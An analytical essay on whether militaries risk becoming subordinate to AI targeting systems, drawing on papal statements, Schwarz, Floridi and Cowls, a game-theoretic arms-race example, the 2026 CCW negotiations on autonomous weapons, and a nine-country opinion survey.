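An officer who approves whatever her software proposes looks rather like its subordinate, even though the software has no rank and can't punish her for refusing. Two popes, a group of European experts and several scholars have warned that machines could come to direct people, in this way or in others. Their warnings cover at least five different possibilities, and the case is much stronger for some than for others.

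### The worry in its holders' words

In a June 2024 address to G7 leaders, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), Pope Francis distinguished choosing from deciding. A machine can choose, in that it picks one of several options by fixed criteria or statistical inference. Deciding also takes practical wisdom, which Greek philosophers called *phronesis*, and Francis wanted decisions always left to people. He said that taking away people's ability to decide about their own lives would condemn humanity to a future without hope, "dooming them to depend on the choices of machines". He then asked governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

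Francis had civilians in mind as well as soldiers. One of his examples is a program that helps a judge decide whether a prisoner may serve his sentence at home, by predicting whether he will offend again. The judge and the prisoner could both be subordinate, in different ways. The judge may come to accept the prediction without thinking, while the prisoner's future depends on a calculation he can't influence. In war, the officer takes the judge's place and the person she targets takes the prisoner's, and a safeguard for one may not help the other.

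Francis's successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to artificial intelligence. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and presented it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* quotes his warning that day about autonomous weapons "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively". The Washington Examiner's *Pope Leo frames AI warfare as moral challenge in Rome speech* (2026) reported that he had already told students in Rome that armies' use of AI needed closer oversight, so that it "does not absolve humans of responsibility for their choices".

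In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to scientists on 30 October, Leo XIV (2026) called machines tools, not persons, because, he said, quoting the encyclical, they have no experiences and no body, and don't know from the inside what responsibility means. This is consistent with his warning about weapons beyond human reach, since a thing can escape human control without being a person, as when a fire lit to clear a field spreads. Leo also insisted that the future of the technology is not predetermined and that people have a duty to guide it, change it and sometimes reject it. He therefore treats servitude to machines as a danger people can still avoid.

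The European Union's expert group on artificial intelligence was more guarded than the popes, who allow no exception for decisions to kill. Its 2019 principle, *Respect for human autonomy*, requires that AI systems not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans", and that they leave people a meaningful opportunity to choose. "Unjustifiably" implies that some subordination is acceptable. A driver who waits at a red light, for example, follows a machine's direction and accepts it because the light serves a purpose he shares. But the word leaves open what would count as a justification, and an army could argue that subordinating people to machines saves the lives of its own soldiers.

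### Five forms of subordination

People defer to a machine when they adopt its judgement in place of their own. The US Army has been developing ATLAS, a targeting system for ground vehicles. According to Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the software searches sensor data and gives the crew a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. A gunner who always fires at the first object on the list has deferred to the software. Schwarz cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's finding that people tend to treat a sophisticated machine as an expert and themselves as novices.

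A gunner may also find it harder to judge when to doubt a machine than when to doubt a person. If her commander gives a dubious order, she knows something of his training and prejudices, but she is unlikely to know what her software learned from its training pictures. Schwarz gives the example of a network that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs, which relied largely on whether there was snow in the background. Deference isn't always a failing, since a sensible patient defers to her doctor. But if people follow bad proposals as readily as good ones, their deference has become subordination, and the planted targets described earlier would reveal this.

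Dependence means that people can no longer act without the machine. The study of Maven mentioned earlier found that twenty people could do the targeting work of more than two thousand. If an army reassigns the rest, it can't quickly return to the old method, even if they all remember how. Commanders could test for dependence by switching the system off during an exercise and seeing which tasks stop. A unit can be dependent without being deferential, because its officers may question every proposal and still be unable to find targets without the machine.

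With tempo, the machine's speed sets the pace at which people have to work. Phalanx and SeaRAM, two naval missile defences, finish an engagement within seconds, so the crew can't consider each incoming missile. MacIntosh's case of the aircraft carrier explains why few people object. ATLAS is a more doubtful case. Its purpose is to let crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can by hand, and whether this rushes anyone depends on which part of the work gets faster. Suppose that a crew now takes 24 seconds to find and identify a target and 6 seconds to consider whether to fire:

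| | Finding and identifying | Considering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 24 seconds | 6 seconds | 30 seconds |
| With fast software | 4 seconds | 6 seconds | 10 seconds |
| With slower software | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |

Both versions of the software meet the army's goal, but the slower one does so only if the crew gives up two-thirds of its thinking time. People who control their own pace slow down when a target looks doubtful, so the sign of this kind of subordination is that the crew spends no more time on hard cases than on easy ones.

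Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if a machine works faster than its makers can follow, "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off" (quoted in Schwarz). In 2010, for example, high-frequency trading programs took 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes, and it took years to work out why. Share prices recovered most of the loss that day, but nobody could undo the damage from a similar exchange between two sides' weapons.

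Loss of skill means that people get worse at judging because they no longer practise. An analyst who has spent five years confirming the software's classifications may not notice on her own that a naval base now has a playground. Loss of skill differs from dependence, because an army can have too few staff even if all of them are competent, or plenty of staff who no longer are. If skill were being lost, analysts who use the software would do worse without it each year, while colleagues who still work by hand would not. Schwarz says software updates add to the problem, because operators can't learn how a system fails if it keeps changing.

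Schwarz is most concerned about moral skill, and fears that soldiers will lose the ability to make life-and-death decisions or to feel their weight. The argument is plausible, but Schwarz offers it as a risk, not as a measured effect. Measuring it would be difficult because testers would need agreed answers to moral questions. They could at least check whether an officer notices that a case is hard and asks, for instance, who else lives in the building. Armies could maintain the skill in simulators, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. But simulated decisions endanger nobody, so they may not preserve soldiers' sense of the weight of real ones.

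People are dominated when they live under a power they can't check or revoke, even if it does them no harm. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a kind master still dominates his slave, because the slave has no protection if the master's mood changes. In a military example, an army might keep armed drones over a district and let them select their own targets. Even if the drones had hurt nobody so far, the residents would have no say over what could make a resident a target.

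The sign of domination is that the people exposed to a power cannot get its decisions examined, reversed or put right. Leo XIV asked for similar safeguards in October, when he called for institutions through which people could examine and challenge decisions about artificial intelligence and obtain a remedy for harm. He said that a person whose name goes on a list of suspects risks being reduced to a piece of data. A commander who has launched weapons she can't recall can also be exposed to a power she can't revoke, though she at least chose to launch them.

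### Schwarz on the operator inside the system

Schwarz thinks that several of these pressures combine until the operator no longer controls the weapon in any morally meaningful way. The argument adopts three conditions from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. To be in control of what she does, a person has to see herself as a moral agent, know enough to act as one, and decide by a process that is her own. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

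1. An operator exercises meaningful control over a killing only if she meets these conditions.
2. Software that learns from data reaches its results in ways that she can't inspect, so she doesn't know enough.
3. Its speed and apparent authority lead her to react instead of deliberating, so the process is not her own.
4. So a human operator does not guarantee meaningful control.

Schwarz compares the operator to an ".exe file", a program that the larger system runs when it needs one. The comparison fits an ATLAS gunner with two seconds to think much better than an analyst who has an afternoon, her own sources and a superior who welcomes refusals. Schwarz would answer that armies buy these systems for speed, and that speed and efficiency are part of the technology's logic. But software can produce a list of targets overnight for people to study in the morning. If armies demand speed, the pressure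 comes from them and their enemies, and commanders could relieve some of it. Schwarz therefore explains well how people lose control in the systems that armies want, but shows less convincingly that they have to lose it.

### Keeping the power to take it back

*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) describes how people could hand over many decisions to machines without becoming subordinate to them. Floridi and Cowls argue that anyone who uses artificial intelligence gives up some power to decide, so people should keep the power to choose which decisions they make themselves. They may give up a decision when a reason such as better results outweighs the loss of control, but they must be able to take it back. Floridi and Cowls call this "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model, and give the example of a pilot who can turn off the autopilot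 and fly the plane.

This corresponds to the weakest of the four meanings of "non-transferable", under which a transfer is valid as long as the giver can revoke it. It explains why a minister isn't subordinate to the civil servants who draft her letters, although she reads few of them. It also gives people a reason to delegate more, since handing over a task is less risky if they can take it back.

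The switch gives the pilot only part of the power, however. She also has to be able to fly, and to notice in time that something is wrong. If she lost her skill, she wouldn't dare use the switch, and if events moved too fast, she might not have time to reach for it. Floridi and Cowls accept a further condition, that people must know how the machine would act in their place before they can sensibly choose who should decide. An officer who doesn't know that her software confuses ambulances with troop carriers has no particular reason to take the decision back.

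The model also allows delegation whenever the reasons are good enough, and in war somebody can nearly always argue that a machine would get better results. In one of the six documents, a 2018 report, a committee of the British House of Lords set a stricter rule, that nobody should ever give artificial intelligence the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. Floridi and Cowls treat this as a narrower expression of the same principle, but it is a different kind of rule, because a person who keeps meta-autonomy could choose to delegate killing and the committee's rule would forbid that choice.

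Finally, the model protects only people who had the power to decide in the first place. The residents under the drones never delegated a decision, so they have none to take back. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that the power to delegate is unequally distributed, and address this under the separate principle of justice. Meta-autonomy can therefore at most keep commanders from becoming subordinate, without preventing the domination of the people they fight.

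### When withdrawing the machines would lose the war

A commander may have the switch, the skill and the knowledge, and still be unable to use them because the enemy would win. Military competition pushes armies to delegate even when every commander would prefer not to. In this invented example, two equally strong armies each choose whether to keep targeting decisions with people or let machines make them. If both do the same, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one delegates, it wins 80 per cent of the time. Each army regards the harm done by delegating, including wrongful deaths and lost control, as equivalent to losing 10 percentage points of its chance of victory. Subtracting 10 from the chance of winning of any army that delegates gives these scores:

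| | B keeps the decisions with people | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the decisions with people** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 70 |
| **A delegates** | A 70, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

A and B each score 20 points more by delegating, whatever the other does. So both delegate and score 40 each, although each would have scored 50 if neither had delegated. A can take its decisions back at any time, but if it does so alone, its score falls from 40 to 20. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

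The result depends on the size of the advantage. Delegating is worthwhile only if its harm counts for less than the 30 points of victory it brings. The advantage is enormous against a wave of missiles but may be close to nothing against a building. An army that cites competition as a reason to delegate should therefore have to show what it would lose by not delegating in that particular kind of attack, rather than in war generally. Competition may even be a reason not to delegate if the enemy has learned to fool the machines.

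An army can need a weapon to win without being subordinate to it. Most armies would lose without artillery, but their gunners are not subordinate to the guns. The enemy constrains the commander's choices, as enemies did long before computers. Taking a decision back from a machine may do an army great harm, but that doesn't by itself make the power to do so nominal. States have given up weapons that worked, such as poison gas.

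The power to take decisions back from machines exists only in name if no foreseeable circumstances would lead anyone to use it. A general who claims to have kept this power should be able to say when she would withdraw the machines, and to point to an exercise in which she did. She also needs to know how long the withdrawal would take. If an army needs eighteen months to retrain the staff it dismissed, and its wars last six months, its commanders can take decisions back only between wars.

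The example also helps explain Leo XIV's claim that the future is not predetermined. The claim seems false of each army separately, because an army that holds back alone does badly, but it is true of the two together, because both would gain if both held back. In October Leo warned against treating the technology merely as a race to be won, and said that the world now lacks the institutions to put ethical principles into practice more than it lacks the principles themselves. If competition makes the power to choose nominal, he is right to look to institutions, because no commander can restore that power by being more conscientious.

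### Three objections

Critics reply that machines have no will to be subordinate to, that people have always relied on tools, and that the real masters are the people behind the machines. None of these replies disposes of the whole worry:

| Claim | "Machines have no will" | "Reliance on tools is old" | "The real masters are people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Stands | Stands | Partly defeated, since officers also defer to the designers |
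| Dependence | Stands | Mostly defeated | Stands, partly as dependence on a supplier |
| Tempo | Stands | Defeated as a new danger, but not as a danger | Defeated where commanders set the pace |
| Loss of skill | Stands | Defeated for technical skills, but not for moral ones | Stands |
| Domination | Defeated as a claim about machines | Stands | Defeated as a claim about machines, but people still dominate |

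The critics argue that people cannot be subordinate to machines, because subordination in the military sense requires a superior with a will. A sergeant is subordinate to a captain who wants something done, whereas a targeting system wants nothing. Leo's own statement that machines are tools and not persons seems to support the critics here.

But most of the five claims describe what happens to people, and don't require the machine to have a will. Workers on an assembly line have to keep up with the belt, even though it has no will. Wiener wrote that when an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it hardly matters that they are flesh and blood. People may also defer to a machine as if it had a will. Schwarz cites a 2017 master's thesis by Ilse Verdiesen, which found that military personnel perceived autonomous weapons as having something like a mind. The critic can still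 fairly say that "subordination" is then a figure of speech for bad habits and bad working conditions, but the officer has stopped using her own judgement whatever we call it.

On the usual philosophical account, only an agent can dominate people. A weapon that nobody controls endangers the people near it, as a minefield does, but it does not dominate them. Machines therefore do not dominate people, at least as long as they pursue only aims that people gave them.

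One objection to this worry is that people have long relied on tools. Even Pope Francis told the G7 that nobody can separate human history from the history of tools. Knives helped people survive the cold and also develop warfare. Soldiers now depend on radios, lorries and satellites, and few of them can ride a horse or navigate by the stars. If that is acceptable, dependence on targeting software isn't wrong merely because it is dependence. Losing a technical skill need not matter much either, if the machine is reliable and somebody can check its answers.

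The loss of moral skill is harder to defend in this way. A surveyor can check a satellite position against a landmark, but no instrument can check a judgment that a man ought to die, so if officers lose the ability to make that judgment, nobody may notice. The comparison with old tools also fails for deference, because a knife doesn't recommend whom to attack. As Francis pointed out in the address that the Holy See Press Office published, the person who holds a knife controls it, while artificial intelligence can adapt to its task and make choices that don't depend on the user. The problem of tempo is old, but that is not reassuring, since historians still argue about whether railway timetables hurried governments into war in 1914.

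The most instructive objection is that the real masters are people, and the popes largely agree with it. Francis called technology "an arrangement of power", which lets some people act and prevents others from acting. Leo said in Paris in September that new technologies must not become "yet another instrument of domination and injustice" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). An instrument of domination is something one person uses on another. Similarly, when an analyst has to hurry, it is usually because a commander decided how many targets to attack that day. When she defers to a program, she partly defers to whoever chose its training data and decided how many errors to accept.

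The AI company Anthropic opposed the use of its technology for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, and by May 2026 it was in a legal battle with the American military, according to Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026). The dispute was in effect about whether a private company or an elected government sets the limits on how the technology is used. A company's refusal may protect people from the army's power, but voters can't dismiss the company. Soldiers who depend on such software also depend on its supplier, who may withdraw it or change its terms.

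This objection doesn't cover everything. An analyst's skill declines no matter who owns the software. Commanders also don't choose the pace when it depends on the enemy's missiles. And Francis doubted that users and programmers would remain fully in control of advanced systems. If he was right, some of the harm would come from something that nobody directed.

Together, the objections about will and about the real masters leave little room for domination by machines. Whoever controls the drones over the district dominates the residents, and if nobody controls them, the residents are in danger but nobody dominates them. They might well prefer a human master, whom they could at least petition, sue or overthrow. Leo made a similar point in October when he rejected legal personality for machines. He feared that it would leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity", in the English version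 that Silverman quotes.

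## What have governments agreed must stay with humans?

Leo XIV looked to institutions to keep people in charge of machines. Governments have made several attempts at suitable rules, and almost all of those rules reserve something for human beings. But a government can promise that a person will answer for an attack without promising that a person will choose its target. The main commitments and proposals differ on this point:

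| Commitment or proposal | Must a person choose the target? | Must a person be responsible? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN guiding principle, 2019 | No | Yes | Not binding |
| American directive, 2023 | Not necessarily | Yes | Department policy |
| Nuclear statements, 2022 and 2024 | A person must decide whether to use the weapons | Implied | Not binding |
| Red Cross proposals, August 2026 | Yes for human targets, no for objects such as tanks | Yes | Proposal only |
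| UN "set of elements", September 2026 | Not necessarily | Yes | Not binding |

### Responsibility without the choice

In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The wording is slightly odd, because if accountability can't be transferred, humans will keep it without being told to. The principle makes more sense as an instruction to armies to ensure that a court or a superior can find someone to hold to account. An officer could comply with it and still launch a weapon that picks its own targets.

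The principle has remained in place through the later talks. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the fact that the latest draft still ruled out transferring responsibility and accountability to machines (*Box V*, 2026).

The American directive covers judgement as well as responsibility. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. An officer who decides the area, the time and the kind of target may therefore satisfy the directive without choosing any particular target.

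The word "appropriate" lets one rule cover both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a city, which need very different amounts of supervision. It also makes the rule hard to break. Senior officials decide what is appropriate when they review most autonomous weapons, as they must before development and again before use, but they work for the department that wants the weapons. The department can also rewrite the directive without asking any other country.

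### The nuclear exception

Governments have gone furthest on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. Both statements leave the decision itself to humans, but neither is a treaty.

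The 2022 wording is better because it covers the information that leaders receive. In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported that American missiles were coming, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. If software had passed the warning straight to the Kremlin, a person would still have decided whether to retaliate, but would have had only the false warning to go on, like an officer who checks a targeting system's output by reading only the faulty file the system used.

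Governments gave up little by making these promises. A nuclear launch is an extremely rare decision, and few generals want a machine to make it, whereas an army in an ordinary war may choose hundreds of targets a day. The promises also don't show that governments think every decision to kill is one that can't be handed to a machine. They may only think that a mistake with nuclear weapons would be too terrible to risk.

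### The Red Cross's two limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to keep some choices with humans in ordinary war too. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of anti-personnel mines in the 1997 treaty that banned them.

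The committee finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects that police forces would be tempted to use them, even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort. It expects armed groups and criminals to get hold of them too. A machine that reliably recognised surrender would weaken the argument about unlawful attacks, but it would not address the risk from criminals, who might find a more accurate weapon even more useful.

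The other proposal would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Many other lawful targets are military only because of how someone is using them, and that use can change before the strike. The committee's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. An army could therefore send a weapon to hunt for tanks but not for bridges. The rule would also have applied to the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, because propane tanks at a petrol station are not military by nature.

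On 3 December 2026, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban on weapons aimed at people. The August proposals are narrower than the principle in that title. They would still let a machine choose which tank to destroy, and the crew inside would die without anyone having considered them. The dignity argument applies to those soldiers as much as to soldiers on foot. Treating people and objects differently makes more sense as a way to reduce mistakes, since a machine can identify a tank far more reliably than it can tell a fighter from a farmer.

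Neither limit would affect software like Lavender, because an officer still gives the final approval.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

In 2023 the parties to the convention asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The experts met for thirty days over the next three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and worked from a draft that he kept revising. One version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

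"Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary, and governments disagreed about how far it could vary. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch asked them whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly beforehand. According to Lieber Institute West Point's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), several states were pressing in March 2026 for a binding requirement covering a weapon's entire life cycle.

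The draft that the experts took up at their last session was fairly specific about what the phrase involved. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) picks out these elements:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess legal duties and ethical considerations
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements
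- assurance that only a human can change the targets and the mission
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

A commander could meet all of these without choosing each target, but she would have to decide in advance most of what determines who might die.

In the final week the wording changed to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer modified "control". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatically generated transcript, records the debate. Israel preferred the new order because the old phrase could easily be read as requiring ongoing human control over the weapon's operation. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army may need. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but could accept the new one. Greece could accept it because the text made clear that humans exercise the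 control.

The British argument is reasonable but incomplete. Software that stops a drone from leaving its assigned area is a form of control, even though no person operates it during the flight. But a person has to decide where the boundary runs, and a text that mentioned only the boundary would miss its purpose.

Governments disagreed more seriously about timing. One proposal would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that this contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Bangladesh, by contrast, feared that allowing indirect control would let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural". The Red Cross took a position between them, arguing that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a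 specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

The Red Cross's approach seems the most useful of the three because it fits the test suggested earlier, which is how much a decision leaves open about who will die.

### What the experts agreed on 4 September

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records. The report contains a working definition, which governments had been unable to agree on for years. Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon can fall outside the definition if people have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. If people name only a category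 and the weapon determines which objects within it to attack, the definition covers the weapon.

That is close to the American distinction between a particular formation of enemy tanks and a particular model of tank. It also means the agreed definition, unlike China's in 2018, covers weapons that armies already have. The definition does not settle whether such weapons are acceptable, but governments can no longer easily claim that the talks concern only hypothetical weapons.

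To reach consensus, In den Bosch removed a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He explained, in another United Nations transcript, that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Governments responded to the result a week later, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of measures on ethics and on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France, whose ethics committee had already told French forces to prevent systems from modifying their own missions, wanted further work on limiting that ability.

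The participants also disagreed about what the report meant. The United States praised it for explaining why control and human judgment are necessary to comply with the law. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the language on control and judgment sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Even if Türkiye is right, the passage may still be useful, because a government that accepts human judgment as necessary for lawful attacks will find it harder to defend a weapon whose operators exercised none.

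### Why there is still no treaty

The experts sent their report to the Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it, according to Jurist.

Supporters of new rules mainly argued that existing law was not written for automated targeting. In den Bosch told reporters in March, according to ThePrint, that they see accountability gaps because the law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines. That argument is incomplete, since the people who use a machine remain bound by the law. A better argument is that the law doesn't specify how much they must know about a weapon's likely targets, or how long they may leave it to search. Austria similarly warned in September that without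 legal clarity, each country would adopt its own interpretation. Panama added that requiring human control helps to establish who is legally responsible when an attack goes wrong.

Russia replied that humanitarian law already applies in full to these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for new preventive bans, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide on its form and methods. That concession achieves very little, because a government that defines human control for itself can define it so that all its weapons pass, much as some governments have done with the definition of an autonomous weapon. The claim about reducing harm is Arkin's, and it still lacks the evidence it needs.

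The United States favoured voluntary norms and proposed that states tell one another how they meet their obligations. Its delegation said in September that experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a fresh legal review. These questions are difficult, and a hasty treaty could get them wrong, but careful negotiators could deal with them while writing one. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that countries with the technology are reluctant to accept restrictions.

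The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The conference ended in a compromise in the early hours of 21 November. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 preparing an international instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some governments had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". Switzerland called the outcome a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down".

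Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to another forum, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, and India both warned in September against splitting the work between forums. The mine treaty has more than 150 parties and has greatly reduced the use of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

### Public conscience and the law

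The Martens clause, named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, may still apply where no treaty settles a matter. Its modern form, in Additional Protocol I, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". This gives public opinion some bearing on the law, though how much is disputed. Campaigners argue that if the public conscience condemns killing by machine, the clause gives governments a legal reason to prohibit it. More cautious lawyers read it as a reminder that older rules still apply to new weapons, and doubt that it can outlaw a weapon by itself.

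*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. The other three were identifying possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

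In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower than the non-lethal ones, and the fully autonomous system lowest. But that system's average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in overall support, so opinion varied far more within countries than between them.

The survey also measured respondents' wider attitudes, including whether they object on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. These figures show how strongly some of those attitudes went with support, on a common scale where zero means no link:

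| Attitude | Support for all six uses | Support for the autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI is risky for society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Lethal autonomy is wrong in principle | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Objecting on principle made almost no difference to people's view of military AI in general, but it was associated with lower support for the autonomous weapon. Even for that weapon, a favourable view of AI mattered about four times as much as a principled objection. People who saw AI as risky were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they thought their own army should have such a dangerous technology. Jungherr and colleagues note that their data can't confirm this explanation.

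The results give mixed support to campaigners who rely on the Martens clause. People in nine very different countries single out the same weapon as the least acceptable, which suggests a widely shared unease. But averages near or above the middle of the scale offer little support for the stronger claim that the public conscience forbids such weapons. The averages could also hide a divided public, since a country where half the people answered 1 and half answered 7 would also average 4.

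The wording probably also raised the scores. Respondents judged a *defence* system that attacks enemy units on a battlefield, and many opponents of autonomous weapons accept some defensive systems. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition. The sample also leaves out Ukraine, Russia, Israel, India, and all of Africa and Latin America, so it is at best a partial record of the public conscience.

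Sparrow's appeal to convention assumes that most people find killing by autonomous machines abhorrent, which a survey can test. These results count against that assumption, at least for defensive weapons. They don't test Asaro's claim that people owe consideration to those they kill, because majority opinion doesn't establish what is right. Most people once accepted slavery, for example. Public opinion can still alert philosophers to something their theories have missed, particularly if it persists after people have heard the arguments on both sides. Respondents to this survey gave their ratings without having to consider who would be responsible for a mistaken attack, or whether they would accept more civilian deaths to keep humans making the decision.
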